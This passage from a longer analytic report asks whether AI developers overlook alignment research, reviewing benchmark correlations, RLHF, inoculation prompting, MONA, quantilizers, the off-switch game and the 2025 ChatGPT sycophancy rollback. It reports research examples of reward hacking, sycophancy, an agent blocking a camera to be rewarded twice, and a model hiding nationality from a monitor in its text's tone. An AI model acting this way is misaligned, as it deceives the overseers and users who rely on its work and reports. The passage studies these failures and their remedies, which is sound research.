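A survey of current work makes a fairer sample. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers a year of alignment papers and forum posts, though its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects. The accompanying website, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025), has about 800 links, up from about 200 in 2023, partly because the compilers searched harder. There are now so many tests of AI models that they have a main section of their own. The site's *Evals* (2025) page counts, among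 others, 34 papers on testing for particular capabilities or tendencies, 13 on how well models carry out long tasks alone, and 11 on situational awareness and self-awareness. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) likewise describes current alignment research as aimed at concrete problems in existing systems.

The complaint about content fits the three lists better than it fits the literature of 2025, which includes tests that a developer can use straight away. The complaint is harder to dismiss for remedies. The site's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) page links 24 research agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, and six to the difficulty of building agents that accept being switched off. But an agenda is a plan of work, so these counts don't show whether any of the plans succeeded.

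### Ideas that nobody can check yet

Some warnings are of little use to developers because nothing they could observe today would show whether the warnings are true. A commenter on the forum post *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* complains about people who say that work on current language models "isn't real alignment" because it doesn't get the AI to care about anything. The commenter asks how these people know this, and what it would mean for the claim to be true or false.

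Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, object more broadly to deriving research topics from distant risks through a series of verbal steps. They conclude that alignment theory of this kind is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research. Long chains of argument are fragile. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, the chance that all five are right is only about 33%. Ren and colleagues make an exception for speculation that identifies possible failures early. Most of them work at the Center for AI Safety, so they are hardly hostile to the subject.

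To show how little armchair reasoning settles, Ren and colleagues set out opposing arguments about several research areas and then took measurements. For example, more capable models might be harder to trick because an intelligent system would not fall for trivial tricks, or attackers might improve as fast as defenders. More capable models did better on an older set of deliberately tricky text questions, but somewhat worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. A developer could not have predicted these results from either argument. The same criticism applies to optimistic arguments as much as to alarming ones. Ren and colleagues' collection includes the claim that smarter AI systems will naturally behave more morally.

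Byrnes claims that reward-trained agents will go on making money until they can plan around their developers. Someone who thinks these agents will never become dangerous expects the same profits. An observation that two theories predict equally well doesn't change the odds between them, so ten years of successful products wouldn't favor either view. Nobody set out to make the claim hard to test, and it may be right, but a developer can only judge it by the argument for it.

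Researchers can test Byrnes's view that chatbots behave decently because they learned from human text. If he is right, models should be more callous or deceptive the more their ability comes from reinforcement learning on tasks. He believes this has begun in reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, though he gives examples but no measurements. A company could compare the same model before and after that stage of training.

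Researchers have already tested other ideas from the literature. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems on the 2016 list into small simulated worlds. Two standard learning algorithms became good at collecting the visible reward but failed where it left out something the designers wanted. The designers expected this because neither algorithm had a way to handle the omission, so the result is weak evidence that the problem will arise in practice. However, anyone could now use the worlds to test a proposed remedy. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reports that one remedy, which treats the stated reward as incomplete, avoids side effects "to some degree".

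*Safetywashing* reports that sycophancy grew worse as chat models became more capable. Ren and colleagues found almost the same trend in base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants. The usual explanation, that human raters reward agreement, therefore can't be the whole explanation, and a developer who changed only the way raters score answers might not solve the problem.

### Whether developers will find the fixes anyway

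A coding model that has learned to rewrite its tests collects the reward without getting better at programming, so further training wastes the company's money. A company that wants a more capable model has to stop the cheating, whether or not anyone there has read about reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues accepted part of this argument in 2016. They expected developers of simple systems to catch such faults as they went along, losing some advertising revenue, for example. They also thought that better oversight methods would help reinforcement learning, apart from any benefit to safety.

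According to this argument, capabilities researchers have a selfish reason to read about reward hacking, because whoever stops it first gets the better model. That incentive means they will probably look for a fix, but they could still spend months developing one that has already been published.

A stronger version of the argument is that nobody needs to look for fixes, because models become safer by themselves as they become more capable. The best evidence on this comes from *Safetywashing*, whose title means passing off capability gains as safety progress. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including mathematics, common sense and medical exam questions. They standardized the benchmark scores and found the weighted combination that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation and gave each model a single capability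 score.

They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

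| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understands long passages (used in oversight experiments) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answers hard science questions (used in oversight experiments) | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Gives good answers in conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
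| Gives answers that users prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Seeks little power in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −46.1% |
| Does not flatter the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

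Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability. For the 21 models whose training compute they could estimate, correlations with compute were mostly similar to those with capability. A developer who only wants a better score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA can therefore train a larger model without knowing the alignment literature.

Sometimes the choice of formula decides whether a benchmark measures safety. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%, which helps people judge when to trust it. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the actual outcome, where lower is better. If a model's stated confidence is always c and it is right with probability p, its score is (p − c)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term measures calibration. A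 model with 50% confidence that is right half the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. An overconfident model with 90% confidence that is right 80% of the time gets a better score, 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. In language models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first term alone.

The correlations are less damaging to the alignment literature than they look. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena reward helpful answers, and more capable models give more of them. GPQA is deliberately difficult so that experimenters can test whether people can get the truth out of a system that knows more than they do. Such an experiment measures the people's success, and the model's own score is little evidence of that. Ren and colleagues reply that existing evaluations of oversight don't separate the people's success from the model's score, and that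 researchers increasingly use the term "oversight" for work that simply improves mathematical performance.

The sample was also small and very mixed. It included both Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat and Llama-3 70B Instruct, which has about 140 times as many parameters. A range this wide tends to raise correlations, so they might be weaker among the best models of a given year. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%, so it is hard to tell high correlations from low ones. Every model in the study is now at least two years old, and Ren and colleagues advise measuring again whenever training methods change.

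The bottom rows of the table count against the bolder argument. More capable models were more sycophantic and contained more information that would help someone build a weapon. Scale alone made these two problems worse, so somebody has to work on them if they are to go away.

The more defensible form of the argument is that companies do work on problems that lose them customers. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They write that Boeing accepted unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors, and that two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Boeing lost a great deal of business, but only after the crashes. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development, when few customers have had a chance to complain. And a company has little commercial reason to remove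 a flaw that customers enjoy. For example, people who like hearing that their business plans are brilliant may well keep paying for a chatbot that overpraises them.

Commercial pressure therefore works best on faults that developers can see and that make the product worse, as rewriting tests usually does. Even these faults may go unnoticed for a time. Amodei and colleagues observed that reward hacking often escapes detection when it happens inside a larger system.

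### What a warning can save

A problem statement without a remedy can still save a developer work if the paper also shows which test to run or which fix will fail. *Concrete Problems* does this repeatedly. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a cleaning robot from breaking things, and penalises it for every difference between the room's current state and its starting state. Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot would then resist all change, including changes made by other people. The engineer might instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can also cause harm, since a robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy box will drop it.

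Penalising the robot's influence over its surroundings also has problems. One measure of influence is empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of actions can carry about the future state of the world. An agent that can only press a button or leave it alone has at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off the electricity to a million homes. If a bystander writes down everything the agent does, the agent's empowerment is as high as it can be, although nothing important has changed. A penalty on empowerment could also give the robot a reason to smash a vase today so that it no longer has the option of smashing it tomorrow.

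These demonstrations show that an obvious fix fails, and a developer can act on them. How much trouble they save depends on how an engineer would otherwise have discovered the flaw. An engineer who trains the robot in simulation might see it blocking people's way within a day, so reading the paper would have saved that day. Reading it would save far more if the penalty were already in a product when the flaw appeared. However, the demonstrations are thought experiments, and a real trained robot might behave differently.

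Amodei and colleagues also describe tests, such as the trip wire, which is essentially a shortcut planted to show whether a coding model cheats. They also recommend realistic versions of the "delusion box", a setting in which an agent can distort its own perceptions so that it appears to be succeeding. Developers could have built either test in 2016. Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton is useful in the same way. He can't tell them which reward to use, but if his argument is right, it would save them from relying on user feedback to correct a bad one.

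Somebody has to put an alignment idea into machine learning terms before most developers can test it, and Ngo doubts that this work was worthwhile. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* he writes that he now thinks much less of his own paper on alignment from a deep learning perspective, which mainly aimed to make the ideas intelligible to machine learning researchers. He calls it a significant mistake that the funder Open Philanthropy, among others, pushed hard for engagement with them. These researchers raised objections that he saw as nitpicking. Even those who accepted an idea in principle found it hard to follow through, which he attributes partly to what it would have meant for their identities and careers. He mentions "goal misgeneralization" and also a paper that formalised instrumental convergence, and he thinks that paper did little good.

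Ngo and Ren want nearly opposite things. Ren and colleagues would have researchers replace verbal argument with measurement, while Ngo thinks that early contact with machine learning harms half-formed ideas. His evidence is mostly his own memory of these exchanges, and he allows that Owain Evans's work may be an exception. Evans studies "out-of-context reasoning", in which a model draws on facts from its training that don't appear in the prompt, and Ngo accepts that machine learning terms seem to have helped Evans and others do interesting experiments. He also agrees that machine learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise. If Ngo is right about the rest, the better versions of the ideas are in long forum posts full of unfamiliar terms, which take much longer to read than conference papers.

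## What became of the methods alignment researchers proposed

Some ideas from the alignment forums became training methods. We can use their histories to check the first two conditions for harm, that a usable result existed in time and that the developers who needed it neither knew it nor reached it another way. A long gap between proposal and use doesn't prove that developers were unaware of a method, because a company may know it well and still wait until somebody shows that it works on a large model, or until the benefit justifies the expense.

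### Learning a reward from human comparisons

RLHF has probably spread further than any other alignment method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks that people can judge but struggle to define, such as scrambling an egg. They cited Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on the danger of rewarding something other than what people want.

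Contractors compared short clips of an agent playing a game or moving a simulated robot, and the team kept refitting a reward model to these judgements while the agent trained. Up to five hours of human time was enough for most of the standard tasks the team tried, with feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. A simulated robot also learned to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function, from about an hour of human time.

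Christiano and colleagues say they follow two papers, from 2012 and 2014, that had already applied the same basic approach to much simpler systems. Their own contribution was to make it work with deep neural networks. Someone with no interest in alignment might well have done the same a little later.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. They hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and rank the model's own answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the examples, used the rankings for RLHF and called the result InstructGPT.

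Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, an improvement few developers would turn down. The largest InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). They were no less biased, and they lost some ability on standard language tests, though mixing the original kind of training text back in greatly reduced that loss.

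Ignorance can't explain the five-year gap at OpenAI between the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI's own Alignment team built InstructGPT, and Christiano and Leike worked on both papers. Tom Brown, another author of the 2017 paper, later became the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. In 2017 no language model was good enough to make the effort worthwhile, and researchers spent the following years gathering evidence from narrower tasks, such as continuing a text in a given style (2019) and summarising (2020).

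Outside OpenAI, ignorance of the alignment literature is harder to rule out. In 2021 two teams produced FLAN and T0 by fine-tuning language models on public datasets to follow instructions, without human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on versions of both teams' datasets and compared the resulting models and InstructGPT with a baseline trained only on examples written by their contractors. Judges preferred InstructGPT to the baseline in 73% of comparisons, the FLAN version in 30% and the T0 version in 27%. The test favoured InstructGPT, because the prompts came from OpenAI's customers and the judges from its own labelling team. The FLAN and T0 teams may also have known about human feedback and preferred free data.

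By the end of 2024, developers with no link to that team were also using learned rewards. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model for open-ended requests such as creative writing, and fixed rules for mathematics and code. DeepSeek used rules wherever it could because they are harder to exploit, so it evidently also knew about reward hacking.

### Rewarding each step

Suppose a model solves an equation and makes two sign errors that cancel out. An outcome reward model, which scores only the final answer, gives it full marks. A process reward model scores every step and marks two of them down, but training it requires a label for each step. An answer key is enough to label final answers automatically, but *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) notes that checking each step is much harder.

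The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one way to turn these judgements into a reward, which is to take the logarithm of the estimated probability that each step is correct. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so ten steps that are each 95% likely to be right earn a total of 10 × ln 0.95 ≈ −0.51, the logarithm of about 60%. One doubtful step can therefore give a long solution a low total reward even if the answer is right.

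In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that feedback on the final answer produced correct answers with less labeling, while feedback on the steps helped when the reasoning had to be sound. As a rule of thumb, they recommended feedback on the final answer wherever it can be checked reliably and completely, and feedback on the steps elsewhere.

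Six months later, the evidence looked more favourable to labelling individual steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions to mathematics problems, with between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and varied only the kind of label. Step labels gave better results at every number of solutions. Part of their advantage over labels from an answer key could be an artefact, because the problems make it fairly easy to reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. But step labels also gave better results than outcome labels from a larger reward model, which are less affected by this problem.

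DeepSeek tried step rewards early in its work on the reasoning model R1 but gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from the company's report, lists the reasons. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. It also concluded that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs repeated retraining. For R1-Zero, the model's first version, it instead used rules that checked the answer and its format.

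DeepSeek knew the method, tested it and found that its benefits did not justify the resources it required. The decision not to use it follows Uesato's rule, since answers in mathematics and code are easy to check. A process reward model can also fail by learning to favour steps that only sound right. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar problem with the company's learned reward for helpfulness, which the model exploited while getting worse at complex reasoning.

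### Asking for the behaviour nobody wants

Inoculation prompting is much newer and sounds perverse. Developers use it when training data teaches something useful along with some bad behaviour. They add an instruction to each example that asks for the bad behaviour, train the model on the result, and leave the instruction out when deploying the model.

The method can work because training changes a model most when the data contain outputs it was unlikely to produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model asked for a program would write one that cheats on the tests with probability 0.02, or 0.8 if told to cheat. If the only alternative is a program that doesn't cheat, a cheating example pushes the model towards cheating in proportion to one minus that probability. That is 0.98 without the instruction and 0.2 with it, so the instruction cuts the push to about a fifth. The model can also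 learn to associate cheating with the instruction, which makes it less likely to cheat when not told to.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tested harmless traits by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When the examples instead included an instruction about capitals, it later answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

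They also tried the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour on three datasets, but the models still wrote insecure code. A prompt of similar length and wording that didn't mention any fault had no such effect.

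In a paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) reported results on reward hacking, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In the coding test, every training example cheated by hard-coding the expected answer. Even so, with two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems properly after training than before. Prompts that brought out a behaviour more strongly before training usually worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, no prompt brought out the behaviour, so the comparison was uninformative.

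Small changes in wording can make the method much less effective. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues also warn that developers must know in advance which behaviour to name, and that the method sometimes made models more willing to obey harmful requests.

Anthropic adopted inoculation prompting almost immediately. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the company reported in 2025 that it had used the method in the reinforcement learning of its production models. Two of Wichers's co-authors worked at Anthropic, and the research was part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, so its staff did not have to come across the paper by chance.

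Dubiński and colleagues also found a serious weakness in inoculation prompting, because some prompts bring back the behaviour it suppresses. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 harmless examples. When asked its name in the format of those 90 answers, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. When they trained it with an inoculation prompt about adopting "an unexpected character", the rate fell to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. But it rose to nearly 100% when they included the same prompt with the question. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the behaviour back in many cases.

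A developer who ran only the usual tests would conclude that the problem was gone. Less of it may remain after reinforcement learning, because the model trains on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to lie about trivia. When it trained on its own lies, the original prompt later produced misaligned replies 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it trained on another model's lies. Similar prompts produced none. But training on its own answers did little to reduce misaligned replies from Qwen3-32B.

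Other experiments are consistent with this. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two models learned during reinforcement learning to exploit a loophole almost every time the prompt hinted at it, but almost never did so once the hint was removed. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the inoculation to an earlier stage of training and tied it to an invented word, yet every related cue tested still increased misalignment. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when it puts the model's internal state closer to the one produced by the original instruction. Developers could use this similarity to look for dangerous prompts before release.

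A company that trains on flawed data and has never heard of inoculation prompting would be losing out by not knowing the alignment literature. So far it would have lost out for about a year at most, and a company that had read only the early results might have trusted the method too much.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA, the DeepMind method that Byrnes mentioned in his reply to Silver and Sutton, targets cheating that takes several steps. Imagine a model that first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It can choose correct but trivial tests in the first step so that almost anything passes in the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this, because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. At step i, the agent learns to maximise

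rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) drops every term after the first and adds an approval score, which an overseer gives by judging how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without seeing how it turned out. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 for writing thorough tests and then 0.5 for its program, or 0.8 for trivial tests and then 1.0 for its program. An ordinary agent with γ = 1 writes the trivial tests, because they bring a total of 1.8 rather than 1.4. A MONA agent compares only 0.9 with 0.8, so it writes the thorough ones.

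Farquhar and colleagues ran this test-writing task with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The ordinarily trained model earned more reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests, and the MONA model did better on them. The set-up is somewhat artificial because they had told the model at the start to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.

In a second experiment, the model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model stopped mentioning it but hid the information in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model's decisions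 were about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality. The ordinary model still hid nationality when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentioning it, so the monitor had not caused the hiding.

The third experiment used a small grid world based on a 2015 idea of Armstrong's. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the game. An agent with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) later reproduced this result and began to test approval scores learned from data.

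MONA requires that approval not depend on what the action leads to. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task, the cheating returned. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected test outputs or flattering a user in one reply.

MONA also lowers performance. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so MONA would have made it difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers not to train today's systems with MONA and to watch for reward hacking instead. They see MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can't follow.

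The MONA paper traces the idea of training on approval instead of outcomes to a 2014 proposal by Christiano, which means the idea took eleven years to be tested on a language model. A company that doesn't use MONA today is following its inventors' advice, but someone who trained a far more capable agent on long tasks without having heard of MONA would have less justification for not using it.

### Quantilizers and the penalty for drifting

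Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer in 2016. It starts from a distribution of reasonably safe actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so the quantilizer's average harm is at most 1/q times that of the original distribution, even if its estimates of value are badly wrong.

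Developers who use RLHF usually guard against the same danger by penalising the model for drifting from the original. They train it to maximise its average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its answers have moved from those of the original model. The policy that maximises this quantity multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the results to add up to one.

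Suppose the original model writes an ordinary program 89.9% of the time, a good one 10% of the time and one that fools the reward model 0.1% of the time. The reward model gives ordinary programs a score of 0, good ones 5 and those that fool it 10.

| Method | Ordinary | Good | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Always pick the highest score | 0% | 0% | 100% |
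| Quantilizer, top 10% | 0% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 39.7% | 53.8% | 6.6% |
| KL penalty, β = 2, cheating scores 20 | 3.7% | 5.0% | 91.2% |
| Best of ten attempts | 34.5% | 64.5% | 1.0% |

The quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter whether cheating scores 10 or 20. With the KL penalty, one large error in the reward model can determine most of the output. If cheating scores 20, raising β to 8 would bring it back down to about 1%, but then only 17% of the programs would be good.

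The last row of the table shows a common and much simpler method, in which the developer has the original model write ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score. No answer can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the original model, which is the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/10. Practitioners therefore already had an approximate quantilizer, though they had to generate ten answers for each one they used.

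They also seem to have reached the KL penalty by another route. In 2017 Natasha Jaques and colleagues used one to keep a music-writing network close to a network trained on real melodies. Ouyang and colleagues adopted their method from earlier research on summarising, and they list a later paper by Jaques on dialogue among the influences on that research. As a further defence, Christiano and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons during training, so they could correct the reward model when the agent began to exploit it.

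Quantilizers have weaknesses too. If the original model cheats 5% of the time and cheating scores highest, a top-10% quantilizer cheats half the time. If an agent quantilizes ten successive choices separately, a limit of 10 for each choice becomes 10¹⁰ for the whole sequence, which offers no protection. In 2016, nobody had a good distribution of human-like actions for a general-purpose agent. Language models later provided one, but by then developers already had the KL penalty.

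### Penalties on side effects, and the off switch

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* showed why simple penalties on side effects fail. Alexander Turner and colleagues later suggested a better penalty, based on how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. For each goal i on a list, let Qᵢ(a) be how well the agent could achieve that goal after taking action a, and Qᵢ(∅) how well it could after doing nothing. The penalty is the average of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|. Breaking a vase gets a high penalty if one of the goals involves the vase, such as putting flowers in it, while stepping around the vase gets almost none.

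To use a side-effect penalty with a language model, a developer would have to estimate how every answer or command affects the agent's ability to do many unrelated things. This is feasible in a grid world, but hard for an agent that can send emails and edit a company's files. Developers have mostly chosen simpler protections: they let the agent work on a copy of the files and require permission before it deletes anything. So they are aware of side effects, whether or not they have read about the penalties.

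"The Off-Switch Game", which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2016, describes a robot that is unsure of its reward because it doesn't know how much an action is worth to its user. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the user decide whether to switch it off. Suppose it thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the user always decides correctly, proposing the action is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the user stops the robot whenever the action would be harmful. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

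That reason depends on how uncertain the robot is about U and how reliable the user's judgement is. If the user decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should ignore the user once e exceeds 0.4. A robot that is certain U is +10 gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the user ever makes a mistake.

RLHF kept part of this idea. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their method could count as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. In that framework, a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without being told what it is. They fitted several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. Training therefore took account of uncertainty about the reward, but the agent itself just maximised the average of the models' predictions. Choosing questions this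 way even made performance worse on some tasks, which gave researchers little reason to add more uncertainty.

Both ideas have had some attention recently. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game *Minecraft* while treating their goal as uncertain. In the same year Aran Nayebi published proofs about agents that defer to an off switch and are penalized for side effects. Neither project gave developers a tested way to train a large language model. Quantilizers seem to have had no comparable revival, and Farquhar and colleagues mention them only briefly, as earlier work on the same problem.

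### How many fit the complaint

Alignment researchers who say that developers keep missing usable knowledge need examples of usable methods that developers needed but didn't use because they didn't know about them.

| Method | Proposed | First test on a language model | Use by developers | Best explanation of delay or non-use | Fits the complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 2017, from earlier work | 2019 | Standard since 2022 | No suitable model, then too little evidence | Not at OpenAI; possible elsewhere in 2020–2022 |
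| Rewarding each step | 2022 | 2022 | Tried, sometimes dropped | Cost of labels, reward hacking | No |
| Inoculation prompting | 2025 | 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | Hardly any delay there | No, though other companies may have missed it |
| MONA | 2025, from a 2014 idea | 2025 | None known | Performance cost; its inventors advise waiting | No |
| Quantilizers | 2016 | None known | Similar devices in use | Substitutes from another route | Doubtful |
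| Side-effect penalties | 2016 | None known | None known | Hard to compute outside toy worlds | No |
| Agents unsure of their reward | 2016 | None known | Partly, in RLHF | No tested version for large models | No |

None of the seven clearly fits. RLHF comes closest, since developers who taught models to follow instructions in 2021 could have read the previous year's results on summarising, and some may not have. RLHF also changed what nearly every chatbot developer does, which counts against the view that the alignment literature consists only of problem statements.

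Seven methods are too few to show that the complaint is never justified. Even if it were true of a quarter of all alignment methods, a random sample of seven would include none of those about 13% of the time (0.75⁷). The sample is also far from random, because these seven are among the best-known methods in the field, and a method that developers had overlooked would probably be less famous. Companies also rarely publish their reasons for not using a method, and DeepSeek's account of step rewards is an exception.

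## Whether known failures recur because developers had not read about them

The histories of those seven methods mostly bear on the first two conditions for harm. The third, that developers would have used a result had they known it, is easier to judge when a company's own system shows a failure that researchers had already described. Five questions help in assessing each case: whether anyone had described the failure earlier, whether a test or a fix existed, whether the responsible team knew of it, what the developer said went wrong, and what harm the failure did. Companies seldom publish enough to answer all five. OpenAI came close in 2025, after it had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

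### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI revised its personality several times a year. The fullest account of what went wrong is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains each update by reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

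The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also used fresher data and changed how the model used memory, which lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weights of the reward signals can make training favour flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 7 on the main signal and 4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal 1 − w, the frank answer's combined score is 7 − 3w and the flattering answer's is 5 + 4w. The frank answer scores higher as long as w is below 2/7, or about 29%, so raising w from 20% to 30% would make training favour the flattering answer, even though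 both signals still measure the same things.

Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's usual offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new model and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the users' approval and launched the model. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company had not yet made that work part of its deployment process.

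The A/B test deserved less weight than it got. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the signal it had just added to the reward. A model that has learned to get approval will also get it in the test, whether or not its answers have improved. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that users of this version were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees. That doesn't establish that the answers were better either, since people may come back for the flattery.

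The rollout to ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week, began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

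### What earlier studies had measured

Ajeya Cotra, the alignment researcher whose talk had impressed Sutskever, suggested in 2021 that a model trained on human approval might learn to pursue approval at the expense of everything else. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic built tests for this in 2022. In a typical question, a user describes their opinions and then asks the model about a disputed claim. The test measures whether the answer changes with the user. Larger models repeated the user's view more often, and RLHF did not remove the tendency. Anthropic published the test questions.

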